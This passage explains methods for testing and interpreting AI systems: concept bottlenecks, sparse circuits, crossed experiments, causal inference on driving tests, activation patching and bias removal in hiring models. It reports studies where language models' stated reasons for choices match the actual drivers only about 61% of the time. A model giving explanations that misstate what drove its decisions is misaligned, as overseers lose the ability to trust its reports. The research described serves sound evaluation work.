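Leakage is easy to overlook because it does not lower accuracy. Testers can look for it by giving the second stage only concepts that should be irrelevant and checking whether it can still predict the answer. Alshami and colleagues also found that models that predicted concepts accurately often relied on the wrong part of the image. A model might correctly label a bird as having a red breast while responding mostly to the branch.

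A low leakage score does not guarantee that a model bases its answers on its concepts either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average scores of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model, 0.098 and 0.108 for two more elaborate designs, and 0.002 for a fourth. The fourth model's score is low because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) propose another measure but have tested it mainly on artificial data.

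Some developers deliberately let information bypass the concepts, because a fixed list rarely covers everything that matters. The information that bypasses them remains opaque to a tester, but according to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), removing the bypass can substantially reduce accuracy.

### Readable language models

In April 2026, the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* noted that researchers had tried most readable designs only at small or moderate scale. That August, the company Guide Labs described Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that passes its predictions through named concepts. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built a library of more than 33,000 concepts for the model from millions of documents. The model's score for each possible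 next word is the exact sum of contributions from these concepts and from an unnamed remainder.

Madsen and colleagues measured how the concept module affects performance by training models with and without it over a thousandfold range of computing power. The module made the models slightly worse, and the difference did not grow with scale. Larger models also relied more on named concepts and less on the remainder. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison does not separate the module's effect from the effect of less training, so the controlled runs with and without the module are better evidence.

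The exact sum covers only the last step. It shows that a concept such as "legal language" raised a word's score, but an ordinary network still determines how active that concept is. Testers would have to study that network separately.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make the whole calculation readable. They trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. They then searched each network for the smallest part that could do a simple task, called a circuit. On average over 20 tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well.

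One circuit closes quoted text with a matching quotation mark. One of its neurons detects the opening mark, another identifies it as single or double, and a later component copies this information to the end of the text. The full circuit has 12 components and 9 connections.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that this rule would fail on long lists, because the average falls as the list grows. When they tried long lists, the full network made the predicted mistake, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. The circuit was useful for testing because it led them to a failure they had not yet seen.

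*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary networks.

Sparse networks require far more resources than Steerling-8B. They need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary networks of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues also needed about a day of a researcher's time to interpret each circuit by hand, and circuits for harder tasks were only partly readable. They do not expect sparse networks to ever match the most capable models. As a possible workaround, they have trained sparse networks alongside ordinary networks to help explain the latter, but so far only for tasks as simple as choosing a quotation mark.

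## Obtaining a model by varying the inputs

The owner of the porch lamp could hang a blanket around it at noon to find out what switches it on. Testers can study any system this way without opening it, if they control its inputs and record its outputs.

### Why watching is not enough

In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) trained small game-playing programs, called agents, and then analysed them as if they knew nothing about the training. In one game, the agent walks up a T-shaped maze to collect a reward at the end of the left or right arm. The floor is either grass or sand. Agent A had trained in mazes where each floor type always went with the same reward side. Agent B had trained with all four combinations of floor and side.

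In mazes like those in A's training, both agents found the reward about 99% of the time. The analysts then placed the reward at random without changing the floor. When the reward was on the left, agent B still went left 99.6% of the time, but agent A only 53.6%. When they varied the floor instead, B went to each side about equally often, while A almost always went to the side which that floor had indicated in training, so the floor caused A's choices.

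In another game, a patch of grass or sand at the start of a wide corridor indicates which way the agent should turn at the far end, where the patch is out of sight. An agent with no internal memory still reached the correct end at least 97% of the time. It moved to one wall or the other as soon as it saw the patch and then followed that wall, so its position stored the information. When the analysts pushed it to the opposite wall halfway along, it reached the correct end in only 10.7% of runs with one type of patch and 0.4% with the other. An agent with a memory succeeded 99.6% of the time despite the push.

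These analysts had designed the mazes, so they knew what to vary. Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that identifying an unknown confounding feature can be much harder than discovering that something is wrong.

### A crossed experiment

For the language model that ranks bookkeepers, an experiment could go as follows:

1. The testers choose a few candidate drivers and at least two values for each, such as two or ten years of experience and a one-page or three-page CV.
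2. They cross the factors by writing an application for every combination of values. Long CVs then come with little experience as often as with much, so the two are no longer confounded.
3. They randomise the order in which the language model sees the applications, so that position does not accompany any of the factors.
4. They repeat each query several times, because a language model may answer the same question differently.
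5. They fit a decision model to most of the results.
6. They use it to predict the results they held back.

Market researchers have long studied shoppers in much the same way, using a method called conjoint analysis. *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) explains that the number of product profiles grows exponentially with the number of attributes, so people get tired and answer less reliably. Language models are cheap to query, so *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) could test every combination of the freelancer and project attributes it chose.

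The growth in the number of combinations still matters. The eleven candidate factors listed earlier for the hiring model have 2,048 combinations with two values each and 177,147 with three. If each combination took as long to test as a 13-minute simulated drive, running all 2,048 once, one after another, would take more than 18 days. Testers can run fewer combinations if they assume that no more than two factors ever interact. A model of eleven two-valued factors then needs only 67 numbers: one baseline, 11 main effects and 55 interactions between pairs.

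A main effect is the average change in the outcome when one factor changes. An interaction means that the size of this change depends on another factor. Suppose an experiment gives these chances of reaching the top five:

| | No career break | Career break |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 60% | 60% |
| Unqualified | 40% | 10% |

A career break lowers unqualified applicants' chances by 30 percentage points but doesn't change those of qualified applicants. Its main effect is the average of these two effects, a drop of 15 points, which doesn't match the effect on either group. The interaction is the difference between the two effects, (10 − 40) − (60 − 60) = −30 points.

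In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied a four-cell design of this kind to AI agents that search for evidence and write reports. They varied both how an agent selects documents and how it decides to stop reading, and ran all four combinations in each of 1,200 blocks. This let them separate the effects of selection, stopping and the interaction between the two.

### Predicting a language model's choices

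In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) fitted decision models to language models' choices and compared these models with the language models' stated reasons. Each problem offered two options, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. When the options were drugs, the attributes were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the language model had to choose the drug that would best improve patients' outcomes over five years. The same underlying problems also appeared as choices between public policies and between pieces of software.

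Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute. Freedman and Toni sampled 400 of the 2,025 such pairs for fitting and 100 for testing. They presented each pair in four ways, varying the order of the attributes and which option came first, and asked for three answers each time. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with less and with more reasoning before the answer. All four are small and well behind the strongest models of 2026.

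For each of the eight settings and each subject, they fitted a logistic regression:

log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *β*₀ + *β*₁*d*₁ + *β*₂*d*₂ + *β*₃*d*₃ + *β*₄*d*₄.

Here *p* is the chance of choosing option A, and each *d* is the number of levels by which A beats B on one attribute, from −2 to 2. Each *β* is a weight estimated from the choices, and *β*₀ measures any general preference for A.

Suppose the weights are 1.2 for efficacy and 0.8 for safety, with no general preference for A. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, drug B is two levels better on safety, and they tie on the rest. The sum is 1.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.4, so the chance of choosing A is 1/(1 + *e*^0.4), or about 40%, and the decision model predicts B. The inferred driver is safety, which contributes 1.6 towards B, even though efficacy has the larger weight.

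If the testers made the two drugs equally safe, only the 1.2 for efficacy would remain, and the model predicts that the chance of choosing A would rise to 77%. If they made them equally effective instead, the chance would fall to 17%, and B would remain the likely choice.

The fitted models predicted 80.4% of the choices in the held-out problems. A rule that weighted all attributes equally predicted 69.2%, and one that counted how many attributes favoured each option predicted 63.4%. Part of the remaining error is unavoidable, because two answers to the same problem agreed only 73% of the time across its different presentations and repeats. At that rate, even the best rule that gives one answer per problem could match only about 86% of the answers.

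Freedman and Toni also tried a decision model that can represent any interaction, because it treats each combination of differences separately. It predicted 80.6%, so there was little sign of interactions in this task.

The language models' stated reasons fitted less well. Along with each choice, the language model named the attribute it said had mattered most, and that attribute matched the inferred driver 61.0% of the time. Picking one of the four attributes at random would match 25% of the time. When Freedman and Toni asked the same language model in a fresh conversation to score how decisive each attribute was, the top-scoring attribute matched 61.3% of the time.

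The 61% match rate somewhat overstates the disagreement. In about a fifth of cases the decision model predicted the wrong option, so an attribute that supported the actual choice could not match the inferred driver. If all the matches came from the correctly predicted cases, the match rate in those cases was about 76%. In many mismatches, the top two attributes also contributed almost equally. Using drivers inferred for the option actually chosen, Freedman and Toni found 42% disagreement in the quarter of cases where those contributions were closest, but 11% where the top attribute was furthest ahead.

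To check whether the method would identify an irrelevant attribute as a driver, the researchers made control versions of the drug problems that replaced durability with either the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. The language models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of cases, and the method identified it as the driver in at most 1.6%.

The other check was to remove attributes and see whether the choice changed. In three of the settings, Freedman and Toni found 314 cases where the attribute named as the reason differed from the one the decision model inferred was driving the choice. Hiding the inferred attribute changed the choice in 59.2% of these cases, while hiding the named one changed it in 36.0%. When they set the attribute to "medium" for both options instead of hiding it, the figures were 59.6% and 30.6%. Some choices would have changed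 anyway because the answers vary, so the gap between the figures is more informative than either figure alone, and it favours the decision model over the stated reasons.

A separate problem about protecting a hospital from cyberattacks had six attributes. The decision models predicted 84.7% of GPT-5-mini's choices and 89.0% of Qwen3-14B's, and the named attribute matched the driver 64.4% and 56.0% of the time, respectively. All of these problems are artificial choices between two short lists, so the results don't show whether the same weights would predict anything in a longer document.

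### Agents that shop

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents in a setting closer to real use. Their software edits web pages before an agent sees them. The agent opens two product pages in an online shop and adds the one it judges better to the basket. Across more than 80,000 trials with 17 language models, the researchers varied which product came first and whether a line such as "This product is a best seller!" appeared under one of them. They also paired products with different prices and ratings.

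The table shows how many percentage points the chance of choosing a product changed for three of the language models and for 30 people who saw the same products.

| | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, ratings equal | Viewed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | +65 | +30 | +93 | +5 |
| GPT-5 | +62 | +25 | +76 | +17 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +3 | −1 | +1 | +89 |
| People | +5 | +9 | not tested | +4 |

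GPT-4.1 Nano mostly bought whichever product came first. If the better-rated product had always come first, testers could have wrongly concluded that the agent chose products by their ratings.

Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5 responded much more strongly to price when the ratings were equal. Cherep and colleagues infer that many agents choose by rating when the ratings differ and use price only to break ties. This is an interaction between rating and price, which a decision model that adds up fixed weights for each would miss. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers selected new pairs of products to get equal ratings, and these pairs came from a different mix of categories.

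The evidence on price is stronger because the researchers also edited the pages to make the two prices equal. The preference for the originally cheaper product then largely disappeared, so the agents had responded to the price itself and not to something else that cheap products have in common. The researchers did not equalize the ratings, so the preference for higher-rated products could more easily reflect some other difference between the products.

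The size of a difference mattered less than its direction. Once one product was clearly cheaper, a further cut in price had little effect. Cherep and colleagues found that price dominated the choice when the agent's instructions said that the user was on a tight budget. Other single-sentence preferences had similar effects. A decision model of a shopping agent may therefore hold only for the instructions used in the experiment.

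### Reusing existing driving tests

Crossed experiments on cars are expensive, and testers cannot set some variables at all. They may already have thousands of recorded drives, but the features in them are confounded. *Causality-driven Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Guerriero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of road type, which affects both a car's speed and how far it strays from the centre of its lane.

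Suppose half the recorded drives are on straight roads and half on winding ones, with these rates of leaving the lane:

| | Slow | Fast | Share driven fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 1% | 2% | 90% |
| Winding road | 10% | 20% | 10% |

Speed doubles the rate on both types of road. But most of the fast drives were on straight roads, so the overall rate is 3.8% for fast drives and 9.1% for slow ones, and speed appears to make the car safer. To correct this, testers calculate the rate for each type of road and then average over the roads in their true proportions:

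*P*(*D* | do(*V* = *v*)) = Σ*ᵣ* *P*(*D* | *V* = *v*, *R* = *r*) *P*(*R* = *r*).

*D* is leaving the lane, *V* is speed, *R* is the type of road, and "do" marks an intervention. The result is 11% for fast driving and 5.5% for slow driving. The correction works only if the testers know that road type matters and have recorded it, and if the records include some fast drives on winding roads.

*Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (Foster, Hierons and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach in CARLA, a driving simulator. It extends a method that Clark, Prifling and colleagues (2022) developed in *Testing Causality in Scientific Modelling Software* for programs such as pandemic simulators, which can take hours to run. The tester draws a graph of which variables may affect which, collects or reuses test data, states the expected effect of one variable on another,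 and checks whether the data match this expectation after correcting for confounding.

One of their questions was whether an autopilot drives equally well in a different car. They ran routes supplied with two existing autopilots, using both a Lincoln saloon and a tiny BMW Isetta. CARLA scores a drive 1 if there are no violations, 0.7 if the car runs a red light and 0.5 if it hits a pedestrian. The two autopilots that had learned to drive from sensor data had trained only in the Lincoln, and switching to the BMW lowered their average score by about 0.11. That would correspond to 37 extra red-light violations per 100 drives, or 22 extra collisions with pedestrians.

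Foster and colleagues then kept only half the data, so that no route appeared with both cars. The estimates barely changed, at 0.115 and 0.102. Testers could therefore have made the comparison from existing records, without planning it in advance.

A different test checked whether CARLA applied its own penalties correctly. The final score depends on how much of the route the car completes, multiplied by the share it drives within its lane. When the analysis included this interaction, it recovered every penalty it could check. Without the interaction, it estimated the penalty factor for hitting a vehicle as 0.48 instead of 0.60 for one autopilot, and the factor for hitting an object as 0.54 instead of 0.65, so both tests failed although the software had no fault.

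### Other stand-in models

The logistic regression in Freedman and Toni's experiment is a stand-in model, a simpler model that imitates a system's behaviour. Several other kinds of stand-in model suit different systems and provide different guarantees.

A local linear explanation covers a single decision. To build one, testers make many small changes to one input, record the outputs, and fit a weighted sum to them. In the invented hiring results above, such an explanation would give a career break no weight for a qualified applicant and a large negative weight for an unqualified one. Each explanation is right for its own applicant but may not hold for others.

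A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced VIPER, a method that fits a tree to a game-playing network. VIPER plays the game with the tree, records what the network would have done in the situations that the tree reached, adds those records to the data, and fits a new tree. The added data matters because one unusual move by the tree may lead to situations that the network never reaches in its own play.

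*Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) shows the effect in the video game Pong. A tree fitted only to situations from the network's own games imitated the network as faithfully as the standard VIPER tree, but scored −7.6 points instead of 21. *MoËT* (2019) therefore reports both how closely a tree copies the network's actions and how well it plays.

VIPER adapts a method with a theoretical guarantee, but the guarantee does not hold for decision trees. Testers can prove properties of the tree it produces, because the tree is small and explicit. Such a proof covers the deployed system only if the developers use the tree in place of the network.

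Automata suit systems whose response depends on earlier inputs. An automaton has a list of states and rules for moving between them. A ticket barrier, for example, has a locked state and an unlocked state. A coin unlocks it, and a person walking through locks it again. The standard algorithm for learning an automaton, L*, uses two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether the system accepts a particular sequence of inputs. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton matches the system completely and, if not, returns a sequence on which they differ.

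L* recovers the smallest matching automaton in a reasonable number of steps if its membership and equivalence queries are all answered correctly. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) explains that testers can easily answer membership queries for a neural network by running it, but that equivalence queries are generally intractable. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, answered equivalence queries approximately by comparing the automaton with a simplified version of the network's internal states, which requires more than black-box access.

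Testers with only black-box access can try random sequences instead. By the 3/*n* rule, if a single proposed automaton agrees with the system on all 300 sequences tried, testers can be 95% confident that the two differ on no more than about 1% of sequences drawn the same way. *Bridging the Gap* (2024) describes a version that uses more sequences each time the learner proposes a new automaton. But if the ticket barrier jams after the twentieth coin in a row, sequences of ten steps will never reveal the fault.

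Testers can rule out such surprises if they know how many states the system has. According to *Efficient Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications* (2021), a systematic set of test sequences then guarantees a correct result. However, *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) points out that a trained network may not behave like any automaton with a finite number of states.

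| Stand-in model | Best suited to | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum from a crossed experiment | Choices between described options | Average effects of the chosen factors, within sampling error, for the combinations tested |
| Local linear explanation | One decision | None for other cases |
| Decision tree | Repeated actions, as in games | None that it matches the system, but testers can prove properties of the tree |
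| Automaton checked on random sequences | Responses that depend on earlier inputs | A limit on the rate of disagreement, at a stated confidence, for sequences drawn the same way |
| Automaton with a known number of states | Small devices and protocols | An exact match |

Even an exact match shows only that the model behaves like the system. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a language model's accuracy in predicting human choices does not reveal what process produced them.

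### Signs that a model is wrong

If testers leave a causal driver off their list, the system's behaviour may look random when it isn't. If the analysts of the T-shaped maze had varied only the reward's position and ignored the floor, agent A would have seemed to choose at random. They could have noticed the problem by repeating exactly the same maze. If the agent makes the same choice every time in one maze and the opposite choice in another that the decision model treats as identical, the model is missing something. This check fails if the missing feature never varies, such as the wording of the hiring model's instructions.

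Crossing can also create cases that never occur, such as a 25-year-old with 30 years of bookkeeping experience. A language model may respond to the contradiction instead of to either age or experience. In Foster and colleagues' simulations, an autopilot with direct access to the positions of other road users seemed to drive slightly better in the BMW. This was because some routes started the car just in front of a red light, already committing a violation, and the shorter BMW was less often affected. Surprising results like this are a reason to look at the individual cases. Testers can also check whether the decision model predicts decisions on plausible combinations as well as on odd ones.

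A fitted model can match average effects and still miss interactions between features. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) finds that language models standing in for human survey respondents may match people's average preferences but fail to reproduce how individuals trade one attribute against another. Testers should therefore compare the fitted model's predictions with the results for each combination of features, or fit a more flexible model and see whether it predicts better.

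A decision model can fit very well in one setting and fail in a new one, and this is the hardest error to notice. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven language models to choose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. They fitted a utility to each outcome, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the same language models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. If the utilities also drove effort, entries written for a preferred outcome should have been better. Judges who did not know which outcome was on offer chose these entries only 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

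The language models could write better when prompted to. Entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons with entries written without one. The utilities were a good model of how the language models answer questions about outcomes, but did not predict how well the models write.

Other decision models carry over much better. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked language models about kidney disease in patients, hidden roles in the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. For each case, the researchers estimated a single number, which they interpreted as how probable the language model considered the event in question. They used this number to predict the language model's decisions under several framings, including bets at stated odds and stated penalties for each kind of error. For the most capable language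 models, the predictions remained accurate even when both the framing and the subject were new, and explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in the decisions. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker language models.

Smolin and Wilder changed the question but still asked for a decision that depended on the same uncertain fact. Zhou and Ackerman changed the kind of behaviour, from choosing an outcome to working for it. Likewise, a decision model of how the hiring system ranks applications should predict the rankings of a new set of bookkeepers better than it predicts the letters that the same language model writes to them.

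## Obtaining a model by intervening inside the network

Experiments on a system's inputs can show which features change its choices, but not how the system turns those features into a choice. Testers with white-box access to a neural network can also change the intermediate values it computes. Researchers call this kind of work mechanistic interpretability.

Each layer of a neural network receives a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers in these lists are called activations, and they change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. A language model computes a separate list at every layer for each word or part of a word, and each list usually contains thousands of numbers. If the hiring model's ranking depends on an applicant's career break, information about the break has to pass through these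 lists.

### Information that is present and information that is used

A probe is a small classifier that testers train to predict a feature from a network's activations. Suppose they record the hiring model's activations while it reads 1,000 CVs, half of which include a career break, and train a probe on 800 of them. If the probe can then tell which of the other 200 CVs include a break, the activations contain information about career breaks. Most probes are linear, meaning they only multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers used probes, mainly between 2016 and 2019, to catalogue a wide range of information in networks' activations.

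A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use the information, just as a bank's file may contain a phone number that nobody uses when deciding on a loan. A complicated probe might also compute the feature itself, for instance by comparing the dates on the CV. Testers can check for this by training the same kind of probe on the raw input. If it does just as well, they have learned little about the network.

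To find out whether the network uses the information, testers have to change that information in the activations, keep the input the same, and see whether the choice changes. They also need to try an arbitrary change of similar size for comparison, because damage almost anywhere in a network can alter its output.

*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) shows why the comparison matters. In its study of medical triage with Steerling-8B, the language model that passes its predictions through named concepts, suppressing concepts related to medical hazards disrupted 53.2% of correct hazard detections. Suppressing random concepts disrupted 61.7%, so the first result is not good evidence that the hazard concepts drive the detections.

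### Activation patching

The most common intervention, activation patching, copies activations from one run of the network into another. For the hiring model, it could go as follows:

1. The testers choose two inputs that differ in one feature, such as a CV that lists an accounting qualification and the same CV without it.
2. They run the model on both and record the activations. Suppose the model recommends an interview with a probability of 70% for the first CV and 30% for the second.
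3. They run the second CV again, but at one layer they overwrite the activations for the education section with those from the first run. The later layers then calculate as usual.
4. They compare the results. If the probability rises to 62%, the patch has restored (62 − 30)/(70 − 30), or 80%, of the difference.
5. They repeat this at other layers and other parts of the text, which gives them a map of where information about the qualification travels.
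6. They patch in the opposite direction, from the unqualified CV into the qualified one.

The last step matters because adding information and removing it can give different results. Suppose the network carries the qualification along two routes, either of which is enough for a recommendation. Patching the qualification into one route raises the probability of a recommendation, but removing it from that route changes nothing because the other route still carries it. A tester who tried only removal would wrongly conclude that the route played no part.

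A patched run may also combine activations that never occur together in normal use, much as a crossed experiment can include a 25-year-old with 30 years of experience. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over whether such patches can activate dormant pathways, which play no part in the network's ordinary behaviour. Defenders of the method replied that its explanations still let people predict and control the network. That reply is fair if the goal is control, but a tester who wants to know what drives the network's ordinary choices should also check the explanation on unpatched runs.

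### Testing a hypothesis about the calculation

Patching shows where information travels, but testers usually also want to know what the network does with it. They can write a hypothesis as a small structural causal model and check whether the network responds to interventions as the causal model does.

Suppose a bank uses a neural network that approves a loan application whenever income plus savings is at least equal to the debt. The testers hypothesize that the network first adds income to savings and then compares the sum with the debt. But it could also subtract savings from debt and compare the result with income. Both calculations give the same answer for every application, so no experiment on the inputs can tell them apart.

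An applicant has an income of 3, savings of 2 and a debt of 6. The sum of income and savings is 5, and the network refuses the loan. The testers replace the activations they think hold the sum with those from an applicant whose sum is 9. If the hypothesis is right, the network should compare 9 with the original debt of 6 and approve the loan. This swap, called an interchange intervention, gives a variable the value it would have had for a different input.

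Both alternative applicants in the table have a sum of 9 and a debt of 10, so the network refuses them too. An approval after the swap therefore cannot come from copying the network's answer for the other applicant.

| What the swapped activations really hold | Income 7, savings 2, debt 10 | Income 2, savings 7, debt 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Income plus savings | 9 against 6: approve | 9 against 6: approve |
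| Income only | 7 + 2 against 6: approve | 2 + 2 against 6: refuse |
| Savings only | 3 + 2 against 6: refuse | 3 + 7 against 6: approve |
| Debt minus savings | 3 against 8: refuse | 3 against 3: approve |
| The final answer | Refuse | Refuse |

Only the first hypothesis predicts two approvals. But the activations might still hold income and savings as separate numbers that the network adds later, because swapping both numbers also changes their sum to 9. Testers could investigate this by looking for a smaller set of activations that carries income alone.

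If the match holds for every intervention, the hypothesis is a causal abstraction of the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives the formal definition, which requires a map from the network's activations to values of the hypothesis's variables. Intervening on the network must also have the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the hypothesis. In practice, researchers usually test only interventions that swap in values from other real inputs.

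The values may be spread across many neurons and mixed with other information. Distributed alignment search handles this by rotating the activation space, so that each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. It adjusts the rotation until swapping a chosen few coordinates has the effect the hypothesis predicts. Because the method searches for agreement with the hypothesis, testers have to measure its success on swaps they did not use in the search.

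### How the accuracy score can mislead

The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the hypothesis's prediction:

accuracy = (1/*n*) Σᵢ 1[*N*(*xᵢ*, *H* ← *H*(*xᵢ*′)) = *A*(*xᵢ*, *V* ← *V*(*xᵢ*′))].

Here *N* is the network, *A* is the hypothesis, *xᵢ* is the original input, and *xᵢ*′ is the input that supplies the new value. *V* is the variable in the hypothesis, *H* is the set of activations that supposedly holds it, and 1[…] equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

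The hypothesis predicts that many swaps will not change the decision. If the other applicant's sum is 4 instead of 9, for example, it predicts another refusal. A network that ignores the swapped activations also refuses, so it scores a match.

Suppose the sums and debts are each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. For a debt that a share *p* of the sums can cover, a random swap should change the decision with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The average over the ten possible debts is 33%. Swapping activations that have nothing to do with the decision never changes it, so those activations will score 67%. If the testers report 80%, and the network gave the predicted answer in every swap that should change nothing, then it gave the predicted answer in only 39% of the swaps that should change the decision (13 of every 33).

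Testers should therefore report swaps that should change the decision separately from swaps that should not. Irrelevant activations score zero on the first kind. The second kind is still useful because it can reveal activations that hold information beyond the sum. If the swapped activations held the final decision, for example, the network would copy the other applicant's decision even where the new sum should make no difference.

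### Redirecting an agent that plans

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A box pushed into a corner is stuck, so one wrong move can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error. It had no built-in world model or planning procedure, but it played as if it planned ahead.

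They hypothesized that the agent stores a plan as two facts about each of the board's 64 squares: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever does, and the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. They trained linear probes on 3,000 games to predict both facts from the activations for a single square, then tested them on another 1,000 games. These probes did far better than probes given the board itself, so the agent had apparently computed information that is hard to extract directly from the board.

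The researchers drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board. The arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, growing forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some games, the arrows first showed an obvious but impossible route, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the predictions became more accurate during the wait.

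The evidence so far suggests only that a plan is present. To test whether the agent follows it, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. Each linear probe has a list of weights for each possible answer, and adding those weights to a square's activations shifts them towards that answer. They added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random weights of similar size.

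| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own route, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Route of a box, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The researchers had fixed the route before each run, so these are real predictions, and they are detailed because the agent had to complete a whole level in a specified way. But they apply to an agent whose activations have been edited, not to an unedited agent on an unfamiliar board. Random weights also succeeded surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can push the agent off it. The 200 levels of each type were also reflections and rotations of only 25 designs.

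They also examined versions of the agent saved early in training. The agent began to benefit from extra thinking time at about the point where probes could reliably decode its plans. This fits the hypothesis, but it is weaker evidence than the interventions because many abilities improve together during training.

### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used an intervention to find out what drives language models' hiring decisions. They gave each model CVs that were identical except for signs of the applicant's race or gender, such as the name, and asked whether to offer an interview. Every prompt warned the model against bias.

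In simple tests, the models treated Black and White applicants, and men and women, almost equally. Karvonen and Marks then added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black over White applicants and women over men. A decision model fitted to the simple tests would have missed this, because race and gender mattered only in combination with details that never varied in those tests.

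For the models whose weights were public, Karvonen and Marks looked for the activations responsible. They used short, artificial descriptions of people and proceeded as follows:

1. For each layer, they averaged the activations for White people and for Black people.
2. They subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to allow for activations that vary a lot anyway. This gave them a direction in the space of activations, which they wrote as a list of numbers *u* with length 1.
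3. They calculated how far each group's average lies along this direction, and took the midpoint, *b*.
4. While the model read a real CV, they moved its activations to the midpoint.

They did the same for gender. If *v* is a list of activations and *v*·*u* is its position along the direction, the edited list is

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*.

Suppose the two averages lie at 2 and 6 along this direction, so the midpoint is 4. An applicant at 5.5 moves back by 1.5, and one at 2.5 moves forward by 1.5. Both end up at 4, so the direction no longer distinguishes them. Everything at right angles to it stays the same.

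The edit reduced the differences in interview rates to less than 2.5 percentage points in every case, and usually to less than one. What it removed was fairly specific, since the models' average acceptance rate in the simple, unbiased tests changed by no more than 1.8%. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5% for Gemma-2 and Mistral-24B, and by 1% to 3.7% for the Gemma-3 models.

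Karvonen and Marks also removed the names and added a line to the CV saying that the applicant belonged to the alumni network of one of four universities. Howard and Morehouse are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory are mostly White. The models again treated the groups differently. This alone would not show that they were responding to race, since universities also differ in prestige. But the edit for race, which came from descriptions unrelated to these universities, greatly reduced the difference. The intervention therefore helped to separate the effects of race and prestige, which were confounded in the CVs.

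The test on real CVs could easily have failed, because the directions came entirely from artificial descriptions and an earlier attempt by others to remove racial bias in this way had carried over poorly to new prompts. However, the result was only partly predicted in advance. Karvonen and Marks had adjusted the form of the edit after a simpler version damaged some models, and they did not predict how large the remaining differences would be. The result also falls well short of a full decision model, because it does not explain why an instruction to be selective makes race matter.

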